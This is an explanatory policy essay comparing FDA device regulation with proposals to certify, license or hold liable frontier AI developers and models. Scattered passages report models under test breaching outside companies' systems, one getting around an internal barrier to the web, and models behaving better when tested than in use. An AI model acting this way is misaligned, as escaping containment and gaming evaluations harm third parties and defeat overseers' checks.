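The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, drew directly on device regulation in *Safe before sale* (2023). It studied how FDA oversees high-risk products and recommended that developers of the most capable models prove to a regulator that the models are safe before release, with further scrutiny afterwards. This early case for approving models relied more on FDA's product review than on its rules for how companies develop devices.

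RAND, a research organization, has outlined illustrative schemes for AI security that come closer to certifying companies. In one, an industry consortium certifies firms that comply with its standards. In another, the government enforces standards for developers of high-risk AI models. A third authorizes developers to supply the federal government. These schemes address security, which is only part of what a safety certificate would cover.

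The proposals differ in what they sort, and by what measure:

| Proposal | What it sorts | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Depth of audit, with deeper audits for leading companies | How close a company's systems are to the state of the art |
| Illinois Act | Developers, with one threshold for audits | Computing power and revenue |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Developers, with one threshold and no tiers | A feature of the company, such as research spending |
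| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Models | Hazard levels that agencies have yet to write |

The Illinois law, with its single threshold, is the closest to FDA's design controls, and the hazard scale is more like the device classes. Together they would come fairly close to the device system without tiered certificates for developers.

Grading developers would require a measure of how dangerous each company is. One option is to give each company the hazard level of its most dangerous model, including models it uses only internally. A company could then move up a tier by training a single new model, before it had sold anything, and its certificate would have to change just as quickly.

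## The case for approving each model before release

If a developer's certificate had to change with every new model, regulators could instead approve or reject each model. Several prominent people in AI want outsiders to examine each of the most capable models before its public release, and want the government to be able to keep a model off the market. Among medical devices, the closest equivalent is premarket approval, in which FDA judges a Class III device on evidence about that device.

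The idea is several years old. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, proposed an FDA-like regime for AI at a congressional hearing in 2023, according to *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024), which analyzes whether such regulation suits frontier models. *Certified Safe* (2024) set out a scheme for approving frontier models, and in 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies proposed their own versions.

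### What Hinton, Amodei and Hassabis propose

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, called for an FDA-style approval system in October 2026 (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026). He said on a podcast that a company must persuade FDA before it can sell a new drug, and that persuading it takes a lot of work and about a billion dollars. He thinks AI companies should face at least that requirement (ifeng, *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*, 2026). Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) traces his support to a closed briefing for US senators, where he heard the idea. Hinton does not expect AI development to stop. He guesses that the situation will get much worse in a year or two, though he called this speculation.

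Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, prefers the comparison with aircraft. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, June 2026), he proposes that qualified third parties test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could work for a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration or for private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. If the testers found unacceptable risks, the government could "block or deter" the model's deployment, but only over those four risks.

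Amodei used to favor transparency laws because he thought rules written before the risks took shape might create pointless work and miss the real dangers. He changed his position after his company, Anthropic, developed Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic limited the model's release in April because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

Demis Hassabis was still chief executive of Google DeepMind in July, when he proposed a standards body for frontier AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would be modeled on FINRA, the private organization that oversees US brokerage firms under federal supervision. Industry would provide most of the funding, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would set benchmarks that define a frontier model. At first, developers would voluntarily submit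 such models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The rule would apply to models from any country, including those with downloadable weights.

These plans would treat uncertain evidence differently. Hinton wants the company to prove that its model is safe, so a model with inconclusive results would stay off the market, as a Class III device would. Amodei's list of powers lets the government act when an assessment finds unacceptable risk, so the same model might be released. Under Hassabis's plan, whether it could be released would depend on whoever sets the pass mark.

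Amodei and Hassabis proposed limits on their own companies, which makes their warnings more credible. But large developers can afford testing more easily than a new competitor could. OpenAI has been less willing to give up control. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's blueprint could not block a deployment.

### Why the check would come before release

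A developer knows far more about its model than customers or the government do, and even if it publishes its test results, it still chooses how hard to look for problems. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as required tests combined with a regulator's veto, and explain why the two work better together. The regulator usually wants stronger evidence than the company would demand of itself, so the company tests more and follows the regulator's methods more closely. The company also has a reason to behave well over time, because it will need approval for its next product. An auditor who can only publish a report has less influence over how companies test and behave.

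Waiting for evidence of harm is also risky when the harm is permanent. A manufacturer can recall faulty infusion pumps and repair them before they hurt anyone else. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch the model off, but it can't undo an attack that someone has carried out with it. If the developer has published the weights, it can't even withdraw the model, because other people may have kept copies.

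Release is a practical time to intervene because the model is nearly finished, so testers can examine something close to what the public will use. The developer also has a strong incentive to cooperate, and it cannot sell a major model in secret. Carpenter and Ezell list similar conditions behind FDA's success with drugs: the agency can identify the product and its maker, and can observe the tests. They think that AI developers could also be easier to oversee because few companies can pay for frontier training, and that the owners of large data centers might notice an undeclared training run.

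### What the US government already does

Formal federal testing is voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to give it access to their models before release. *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the center had completed more than 40 assessments by then, some of them on unreleased systems.

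President Trump added a second process on June 2, 2026, with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directs agencies to create a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order does not authorize any mandatory license or preclearance. It is also narrower than Amodei's plan, because the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not make a model covered.

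Officials finished the detailed framework by their August deadline but did not publish it. It was still secret on October 13, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies the White House invited to a meeting about the framework agreed to this arrangement. *Scoop* (Axios, 2026) cites people briefed on the framework who said that it excludes open models and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. The exclusion is hard to reconcile with the argument about permanent harm, because open models are the ones a developer can't withdraw after release.

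The government has also stopped releases by other means. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). The public lost access to them altogether. On June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch 12 days later. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law behind it. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion. OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default, according to RANE's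 *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

The administration can therefore delay a model in practice, but no statute specifies what evidence would be enough for approval. Just Security, a law and policy publication, argues that a mandatory permit would need authority from either an existing statute or a new act of Congress.

### Harm before release

Requiring approval before release does not stop a model from causing harm while its developer is still testing it. In August, Meta became the third major developer, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety tests, as Nolan reported. If approval required more tests, it might even create more opportunities for such breaches, unless developers isolated the tests properly.

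Carpenter and Ezell contrast AI models with drugs. A drug that fails in trials sits on a shelf, where it is unlikely to hurt anyone, but a thief can copy an unreleased model and its developer can use it internally. Amodei wants testers to look for automated AI research, but a company could use a model to automate research for months before asking to release it. The federal framework has the same weakness, since officials have reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to release.

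Supporters could reply that regulators can require approval before the release stage. A company needs FDA's permission to begin testing a new drug on people, long before it applies to sell the drug. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of similar approval for large training runs, or for the data centers where they take place. Amodei would add security standards for model weights and prompt reporting of incidents. These measures would help, but they are mostly rules about how a company works. A regulator that wanted to control the risks of internal use would end up overseeing the developer as well as its models.

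### Whether the tests are good enough

Drug regulators usually know what to look for. Liver damage, for example, has standard measurements, and trials can include enough patients to estimate how often it happens. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can do the same for the worst AI risks. Experts may be able to describe a disaster but not estimate its probability, and they may fail to imagine some disasters. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke a model into harmful behavior, but they mostly try what someone has already thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Some models may also learn to behave better in tests than in use.

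*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, in the newsletter Out of Control, questions what "proven safe" would mean for a general-purpose model. This is a serious problem for Hinton's version. If nobody can prove a model safe, a strict regulator would have to block every model, and a lenient one would approve models on weak evidence and give the public false confidence. Amodei's version is easier to carry out, because testers can look for particular dangerous abilities. Passing would mean that a model showed no sign of those abilities under the conditions tested, which is useful to know but much less than proof of safety.

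Hassabis answers the objection by proposing to start with voluntary reviews and update the tests perhaps every quarter. The FDA's powers also grew in stages. The 1906 drug law let the government remove products from the market but gave it no veto over new drugs. Congress added premarket review in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell think AI regulators could also start with lighter rules and learn from them, but they acknowledge that a catastrophe might happen before regulators have learned enough.

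Regulators could also approve a model on condition that its developer keeps studying it, but the record of such conditions for drugs is discouraging. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that FDA approved in 2008, which found that after five years companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to further studies.

Models also change more easily than drugs, so the regulator would have to decide which changes need a new review and whether evidence about one version still applies to the next.

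### Delay and political control

Amodei himself complains that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process in the United States or Europe, and he wants faster approval for medicines discovered with AI. An AI review need not take nearly as long, since testers don't have to follow patients for years. Carpenter and Ezell attribute most of the cost of approval to the required experiments, not the agency's decision.

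The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the executive order's 30-day review window may be too short to identify some risks. Thirty days is also about the minimum for the shallowest of the four audit levels that Brundage and colleagues describe. But EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* notes that industry representatives had argued that a longer window would slow product releases.

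RANE, a risk intelligence company, warns that US restrictions could help Chinese competitors. Applying the same test to foreign models, as Hassabis suggests, would protect American companies at home but not abroad, and people could still download open models from elsewhere. Carpenter and Ezell offer one reason for optimism. Europe once had looser drug rules than the United States, but it later tightened them instead of drawing the United States into a race to the bottom.

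Whoever approves models also gains power over the companies that develop them. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, warns that an administration could demand concessions before letting a developer earn money from its model, which could come to include limits on speech. The Center for American Progress, which has very different politics, worries that a president could hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's. Hassabis's standards body would be more independent of the White House, but it would depend on money from the companies it judged.

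Some of these problems have practical remedies. The NSA director helps set the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends using federally funded research centers, which do not rely on AI developers for money, as independent assessors. Amodei calls for protection against favoritism and arbitrary decisions, and the Center for American Progress wants public disclosure of any restriction and a right to challenge it in court. Congress would probably have to write these protections into law, because a later president can revoke an executive order.

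## The case for disclosure and liability instead of certification

Many people who want some oversight of frontier AI think certificates, tiered or not, would come too early. They argue that nobody yet knows which safety practices work best, so an official certificate would lock in today's guesses and might protect the companies that helped write its requirements. Some would require developers to publish what they do and report what goes wrong. Dean Ball, who also argues for regulating companies rather than models, would let developers volunteer for private oversight in return for protection from some lawsuits. The Trump administration has relied mainly on voluntary promises.

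### Disclosure before rules

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025, and New York enacted the RAISE Act that December. Both laws require transparency reports, published safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protections, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that they use the same computing and revenue thresholds as Illinois's law.

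The reasoning behind SB 53 comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which summed up its approach as "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), a guide to implementing such laws, describes an "evidence dilemma". Because AI changes so quickly, early rules may entrench policies that don't work, but late rules may leave society exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later policy. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so California lets them design their own risk management. It requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check their claims.

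In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) describe California's frontier AI law as a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures". *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

The law firm Akerman compares Illinois's similar publication requirement to securities law, under which the government makes companies disclose information and leaves the public to judge it. The comparison works better for customers than for bystanders. Customers can decline to use a model, as investors can decline to buy a security after reading the prospectus, but a cyberattack can harm people who never chose the model that helped the attacker.

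In a *Wall Street Journal* column summarized by aritang, the economist Roland Fryer argues that regulators can't observe a company's true risks or daily behavior, and that disclosure rules such as the RAISE Act produce paperwork but no information. He prefers rules based on mechanism design, a branch of economics that studies how to give people reasons to reveal what they know.

His criticism applies more to published frameworks than to incident reports and whistleblowers. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the *New York Times*, which had seen company emails, reported in September that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A framework written for the public would be unlikely to include such information.

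Disclosure can also be too slow. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that under such a law, the government might learn of an imminent catastrophe and still lack the power to stop it. The group wants federal experts to have legal authority to respond. A certificate would solve this problem only if someone could suspend it quickly.

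Politics also helped shape these laws. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York first passed an audit requirement like the one Illinois later adopted, then dropped it after months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced. New York's lack of an audit requirement is therefore weak evidence that lawmakers thought audits premature.

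### Private oversight in exchange for legal protection

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a form of voluntary certification. Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, wants a legislature to create a commission that licenses several private regulators, each of which would have to be technically credible and independent of industry. A developer could choose one of them, meet its safety and security standards, and undergo an annual audit. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort, the law of wrongful injury, over harm that other people caused by misusing its models. Developers that did not take part would still face ordinary liability.

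The protection would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, as when an internal system escapes its test environment and defrauds strangers. So it probably would not cover this year's breaches of outside companies by models under test.

Ball mainly argues that governments shouldn't have a monopoly on regulation. Competing regulators could try different methods, including using AI to monitor AI, and could specialize, for example in models with downloadable weights. The danger is that developers would choose the most lenient regulator. Ball answers that the commission could revoke the license of a regulator that ignored violations, and every company that regulator had certified would then lose its protection. That would give careful developers a reason to avoid lax regulators.

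This penalty may be too harsh to use. The commission would have to punish careful companies for another company's failure, and Ball himself calls it "a blunt instrument". Lorica (2026) recalls in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* that before the financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities, and many risky securities got top grades. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, would prefer something closer to Underwriters Laboratories, which has its own standards and has long tested how products fail.

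### The Joint Commitment

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Jensen Huang signed for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, for his company. The other three were Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the four layers of controls that each company promised:

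- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

These layers resemble a quality management system more than product review, because they govern how a company works and nobody outside the company decides whether a model can be sold. The companies' later pledge to hire auditors by December 31 set a deadline for the third layer.

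In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the commitment in many ways a positive step toward a standard for self-regulation, but one that leaves questions unanswered, including what happens to a company that breaks its promise. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

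Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that several of the practices were already in place and had not always worked. OpenAI had disclosed that the model behind a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, got around an internal barrier between it and the web. An outside auditor might catch such a weak barrier, but none of the four layers requires the company to publish the auditor's findings.

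A Reuters/Ipsos poll in mid-September, before Trump and AI CEOs signed a voluntary safety pact, found that 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm to society (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

### Aging standards

Ball observes that developers update models almost weekly. Some legal thresholds also missed the first "reasoning" models, which were plainly among the most capable but gained much of their ability from extra training after the main run. A certificate tied to one model or a fixed list of tests could be out of date before the auditor finished.

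Requirements for how a company works become outdated more slowly than requirements for its models. FDA's design controls have barely changed since 1996 because they require a company to set requirements and test against them, without specifying the requirements themselves. Ball similarly recommends regulating companies, which change more slowly than models. His argument that requirements become outdated is therefore stronger against certifying models than against certifying developers.

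General requirements are weak in a different way, because they leave a lot to the auditor's judgment. During debate over Illinois's audit requirement, the industry group TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* also quotes a state senator who saw nothing in the bill to stop his next-door neighbor from becoming an auditor. Lawmakers then clarified who could do the audits and what the audits should cover, but TechNet still objected. More specific standards would reduce this problem but would need updating more often.

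Waiting for better standards is also risky. In a reply to Ball and other critics of early state laws, the Institute for Law & AI argues that if these laws fail, the likely result is "worse law or no law at all".

### Who gains from certification

Large developers can afford certification more easily than small ones. A threshold based on computing power can make this worse over time, because as training gets cheaper, smaller companies will cross a threshold that once only the largest developers reached. A revenue threshold like the one in the three state laws largely avoids this problem.

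Voluntary arrangements can favor large companies too. The six signatories of the Joint Commitment agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, which gives them a head start over developers that did not sign. Nolan reported that smaller developers were already unhappy in August about the voluntary federal framework that the White House had worked out with leading companies. Ball adds that competitors who share safety information directly may face antitrust investigations, so they need a neutral intermediary.

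Ball worries less that AI companies will capture a regulator than that other groups whose income AI threatens will. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies could lobby a central agency to slow AI, for example by requiring a licensed professional to review AI's work. They would have less to lobby for if the certificate covered only catastrophic risks, though a later Congress could widen its scope.

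He also doubts that Congress would pay for a competent regulator. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips, has bipartisan support but has not received the money it needs. This is a serious objection to any ambitious scheme, including Ball's own, because his commission would need enough expertise to judge the private regulators.

### What lawsuits can and cannot do

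Tort law can encourage safety without anyone writing technical standards in advance. Under negligence law, a company has to pay if its failure to take reasonable care harms someone, so it has a reason to take precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent. Judges can also adapt the law to harms that have happened, which Ball counts as an advantage over laws against hypothetical harms.

OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach. Duball reports that the plaintiffs accuse the company of violating a computer fraud law and cite SB 53 to argue that the agent's autonomy is no defense. Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in its prospectus for a stock market listing.

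Ball thinks courts are a poor way to govern the development of frontier models. Most tort cases are dismissed or settled, so they set few precedents, and juries award very different sums for similar injuries. Only about half the money reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal program for vaccine injuries. Plaintiffs also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Manus, for example, an AI agent from a Chinese startup, ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If the startup had deployed it carelessly and someone had been hurt, Anthropic would have been the easiest target. Lorica raises the same difficulty of separating a fault in the model from a mistake by the company that deployed it.

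Ball also compares AI with the telephone network, noting that fraud victims can't sue the phone company. But a developer has much more control over its product than a phone company has over calls. For example, it can train a model to refuse to help with fraud.

Lawsuits work worst for very large harms, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a $50 million precaution would reduce the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one percentage point. It would save society $1 billion on average. But if the developer could pay only $2 billion before going bankrupt, the precaution would save it just $20 million in expected damages, so it would lose money by taking it. The gap is smaller for the richest developers, such as OpenAI, which was reportedly seeking funding in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. But even a developer that could pay all the damages could not reverse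 any deaths.

Diffuse harms cause the opposite problem. If a model's errors cost ten million people $20 each, the total is $200 million, but each person has little reason to sue alone. A class action can combine the claims, though the plaintiffs still have to prove that the model caused the losses.

Mandatory insurance could help with large harms by making more money available and charging careless companies higher premiums. Lorica doubts that insurers could set those premiums with so little historical data. His concern has a precedent in the 1980s, when, according to Ball, uncertainty about liability left vaccine manufacturers, day care providers and others unable to afford insurance, or sometimes to get it at all.

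Some supporters of liability want it alongside regulation. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, has called for "robust legal liability, regulation" and changes to the race between developers. Ball's scheme would instead protect developers from much of the threat of lawsuits over misuse. He suggests lawmakers could weaken or end this protection above some threshold, such as $500 million in damage. That would restore the right to sue over the largest harms, which developers are least likely to be able to pay for in full.

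### When certification might become acceptable

Much of this opposition is about timing. *Trust but Verify* says SB 53 should not be the last step in US regulation of advanced AI. It says California should strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and respond to the possibility that AI could fully automate AI research. It also predicts that many governments will want confidence that a model has passed appropriate safety tests before they allow its deployment. With reliable tests, qualified assessors and a record of incidents, the evidence dilemma would be a much weaker reason to wait. TechNet's objection would also be weaker if different auditors could apply the same criteria and reach the same result.

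Ball accepts certificates if they are private and optional. As data on real harms accumulate, he would let lawmakers set targets for the private regulators, such as a number of incidents involving injury or property damage. He thinks the rules after the transition to advanced AI could be either broader or much lighter.

The Joint Commitment says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but it sets no date or test for doing so. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the document a start. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, treated it as mission accomplished, in Basu's words.

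Experience in the states could help settle the question. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, describes the states as laboratories trying out different approaches. Once Illinois audits begin in 2028, researchers could compare them with disclosure alone in California and New York, but this will be difficult because the same few companies are subject to all three laws, and any improvement an Illinois auditor prompts will probably also benefit users in the other two states.

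## Can frontier AI risk be sorted into tiers in advance?

Any plan that grades AI developers or their models needs a way to decide which ones belong in the top tier, preferably before anything goes wrong. The FDA routinely makes this kind of decision for medical devices, but it has advantages that an AI regulator would lack.

A device maker states what its product is for. FDA's *Device Classification Panels* explains that the federal rules describe each type of device and give its intended use and class. A company with a new thermometer can find the entry for clinical mercury thermometers and learn that they are Class II. Emergo by UL's *US FDA Device Classification* (2023) counts about 6,500 product codes, which divide FDA's device types more finely. Rogers reports that only about 2% of the codes are in Class III. FDA also knows how most types fail, because doctors have used them for years.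 It at first had too little clinical information to write performance standards for devices that block blood vessels, and it moved them to Class II only after decades of use.

A general-purpose AI model has no single intended use. The same model may draft a letter, write a bank's software and answer questions about viruses. Its developer could declare an intended use, but customers would find others, and criminals would ignore the declaration. European lawmakers ran into this problem with the AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by the risks of its use, and the Council and Parliament then added a chapter on general-purpose models. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the law regulates those models by their capabilities rather than their uses.

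### How device sorting goes wrong

A device cleared through the 510(k) route takes its class from a predicate, an earlier device that it resembles, so it can share that device's faults. Two studies in the medical journal *JAMA* in January 2023 looked for signs of this in recall records.

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined 156 devices with 510(k) clearance that had a Class I recall, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. The researchers could identify predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of the 127 (44%) had used a predicate with a Class I recall. Of the 156 devices, 104 had served as predicates for a total of 265 newer devices, and for 50 of the 104, at least one of those newer devices had a Class I recall. Compared with a matched group, devices cleared on the basis of a recalled predicate were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall later (95%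 confidence interval, 3.6 to 11.4).

Alexander Everhart led the other study, which the University of Minnesota summarizes in *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls*. It covered 35,176 devices that FDA cleared from 2003 to 2018, about 11% of which had a Class I or Class II recall by the end of 2020. Devices that cited three or more predicates under an ongoing recall had a recall rate about nine percentage points higher than devices that cited none, an increase of 81% relative to the average rate. Fewer than 1% of devices cited that many. Devices with newer predicates also had more recalls, perhaps because nobody had yet discovered the predicates' weaknesses. That would be a concern for AI, since the existing model most similar to a new one is often only months old.

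Neither study proves that faults passed from one device to the next. Some kinds of device are riskier than others, so old and new devices of a risky kind would both have many recalls. Matching reduces this problem but may not remove it. Eric Henry, a compliance adviser at a law firm, was not alarmed by the results (quoted in Schmitt 2023, in *Expert*). He points out that companies fix many of the faults behind recalls, so a recalled predicate may be safe again. This is true of some devices, but a sixfold difference in later recalls would be surprising if such fixes usually worked.

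The law does little to stop companies from using recalled predicates. It rules out a device as a predicate only if FDA removed it from the market on the agency's own initiative or a court found it misbranded or adulterated, but manufacturers start nearly all recalls. FDA's draft *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023) advised companies to choose predicates without design-related recalls. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* still lists that guidance as "under construction".

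Small differences between devices can also add up. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* describes how a series of clearances, each for a slightly different material, power source or part of the body, can lead to a device very different from the first. Researchers have blamed this "predicate creep" for failures of metal-on-metal hip implants and surgical mesh. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced 183 descendants to one mesh from before 1976, for which FDA's website has no evidence of safety or effectiveness. Eleven meshes had more than 100 descendants each, and none of them had public clinical data in FDA's database.

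AI regulation already has something like a predicate device. Brundage and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains criteria for "similarly safe" models, and they expect other rules to need similar criteria. A new model may share training data or even weights with its predecessor, so it could directly inherit a hidden flaw.

FDA can also take years to correct a device's class when it no longer fits. It announced the move of soft contact lenses to Class II about ten years after deciding on it internally. Rogers quotes the minutes of a 1993 panel meeting, which record that key data "were contained in PMAs and were not publicly available for use". An AI regulator could face the same obstacle, because developers keep much of their safety testing confidential, and a ten-year delay would span many generations of models.

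Between 2003 and 2007, more than 25 years after Congress created the device classes, FDA cleared 228 submissions for Class III devices through the lighter 510(k) route, according to a Government Accountability Office report summarized in *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*. The office concluded that FDA should either reclassify these devices or require premarket approval for them.

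### Computing power

The computing power used to train a model is a popular measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts and doesn't have to test the model. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, while California, New York and Illinois use a threshold of 10^26. Computing power measures the size of a training run, which used to be a fairly good guide to what the model could do.

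*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that such thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters of chips and models below the threshold are not dangerous. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, outperformed many frontier models in math and coding when it came out in 2024. Yet Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) write in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. Reasoning models give better answers when they compute for longer after a user asks a question. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the EU threshold ignores this later computing. It suggests that a capability that would normally take 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 if the model reasons at length or generates many answers.

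A developer could use this difference to stay below a threshold, or it could build on an existing model instead of training a large one. It could also exploit gaps in the definition. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask, for example, whether a threshold should count failed training runs or the computing used to generate synthetic data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check the figures developers report.

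The EU's threshold dates from 2023. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April 2026 observers expected tens of models to pass it within months. France and Germany had been pressing for a higher threshold since at least summer 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). The Commission can change the number without new legislation, but it had not committed to doing so. California requires its technology department to recommend each year whether to update the state's definitions, but the recommendations go to the legislature, which could delay any change (Goodwin, 2025, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*).

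### Company size

All three states use revenue to identify large developers, and revenue is easier to check than computing power. Lawmakers raised the threshold in California's bill from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York first defined large developers by computing power, then switched to California's revenue figure.

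Revenue mostly indicates whether a company can afford to comply. It is a poor measure of how dangerous the company's models are, and it lags because the laws use the previous year's figure. A company would gain little by splitting itself up, since California counts affiliates' revenue together. But a developer with rich investors and few customers could train a very powerful model while earning almost nothing.

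Ball and Ramakrishnan would use spending instead, for example a threshold of $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This would cover a well-funded developer before it had any customers. They acknowledge that the threshold would miss smaller firms if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier.

### Benchmarks and hazard levels

Benchmarks measure what a model can do, regardless of what it cost to train. Hassabis's proposed standards body would exempt any model that scored below its frontier benchmarks. The body would replace tests once models had mastered them, and would eventually write its own tests and keep them from developers, so nobody could train a model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model trained on specialized data could be dangerous in one field and still score poorly on any measure of general performance. They suggest adding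 separate thresholds for particular risks.

A policy document proposed hazard levels in November, which would go further and rank models by the harm they could do, but nobody has written the levels yet. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that regulators know enough to write them, because experts still disagree about which properties of a model are dangerous and how to measure them. They also warn that developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities if finding one triggered stricter rules. A regulator could run its own tests, but it would first need to know which developers to test.

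The EU has a partial answer. It presumes that models above a computing threshold pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds. The Commission's preliminary guidance says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

### The setting of use

Sorting AI by where people use it is the closest match to sorting devices by intended use. The EU does this for AI systems, and a Texas bill considered in 2025, HB 1709, would have covered AI that affects people's access to jobs, loans, health care and other services. Sorting by use tracks the harm a bad decision could do to the person it affects.

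In practice the settings are hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that under the Texas bill, a small business might have needed a risk management plan just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. A developer could also disclaim risky settings in its terms of service while customers used the model there anyway. Any list of settings would also omit uses nobody had thought of. Some dangers don't depend on the setting. A model that learned during training to deceive people could do so in a bank or a video game.

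### Three invented developers

These measures can rank the same companies in very different orders. Consider three invented developers.

Alder earns $40 billion a year. It trained its best model with 2 × 10^26 operations, but that model is about 18 months behind the state of the art. Hospitals use the model to decide which patients to see first.

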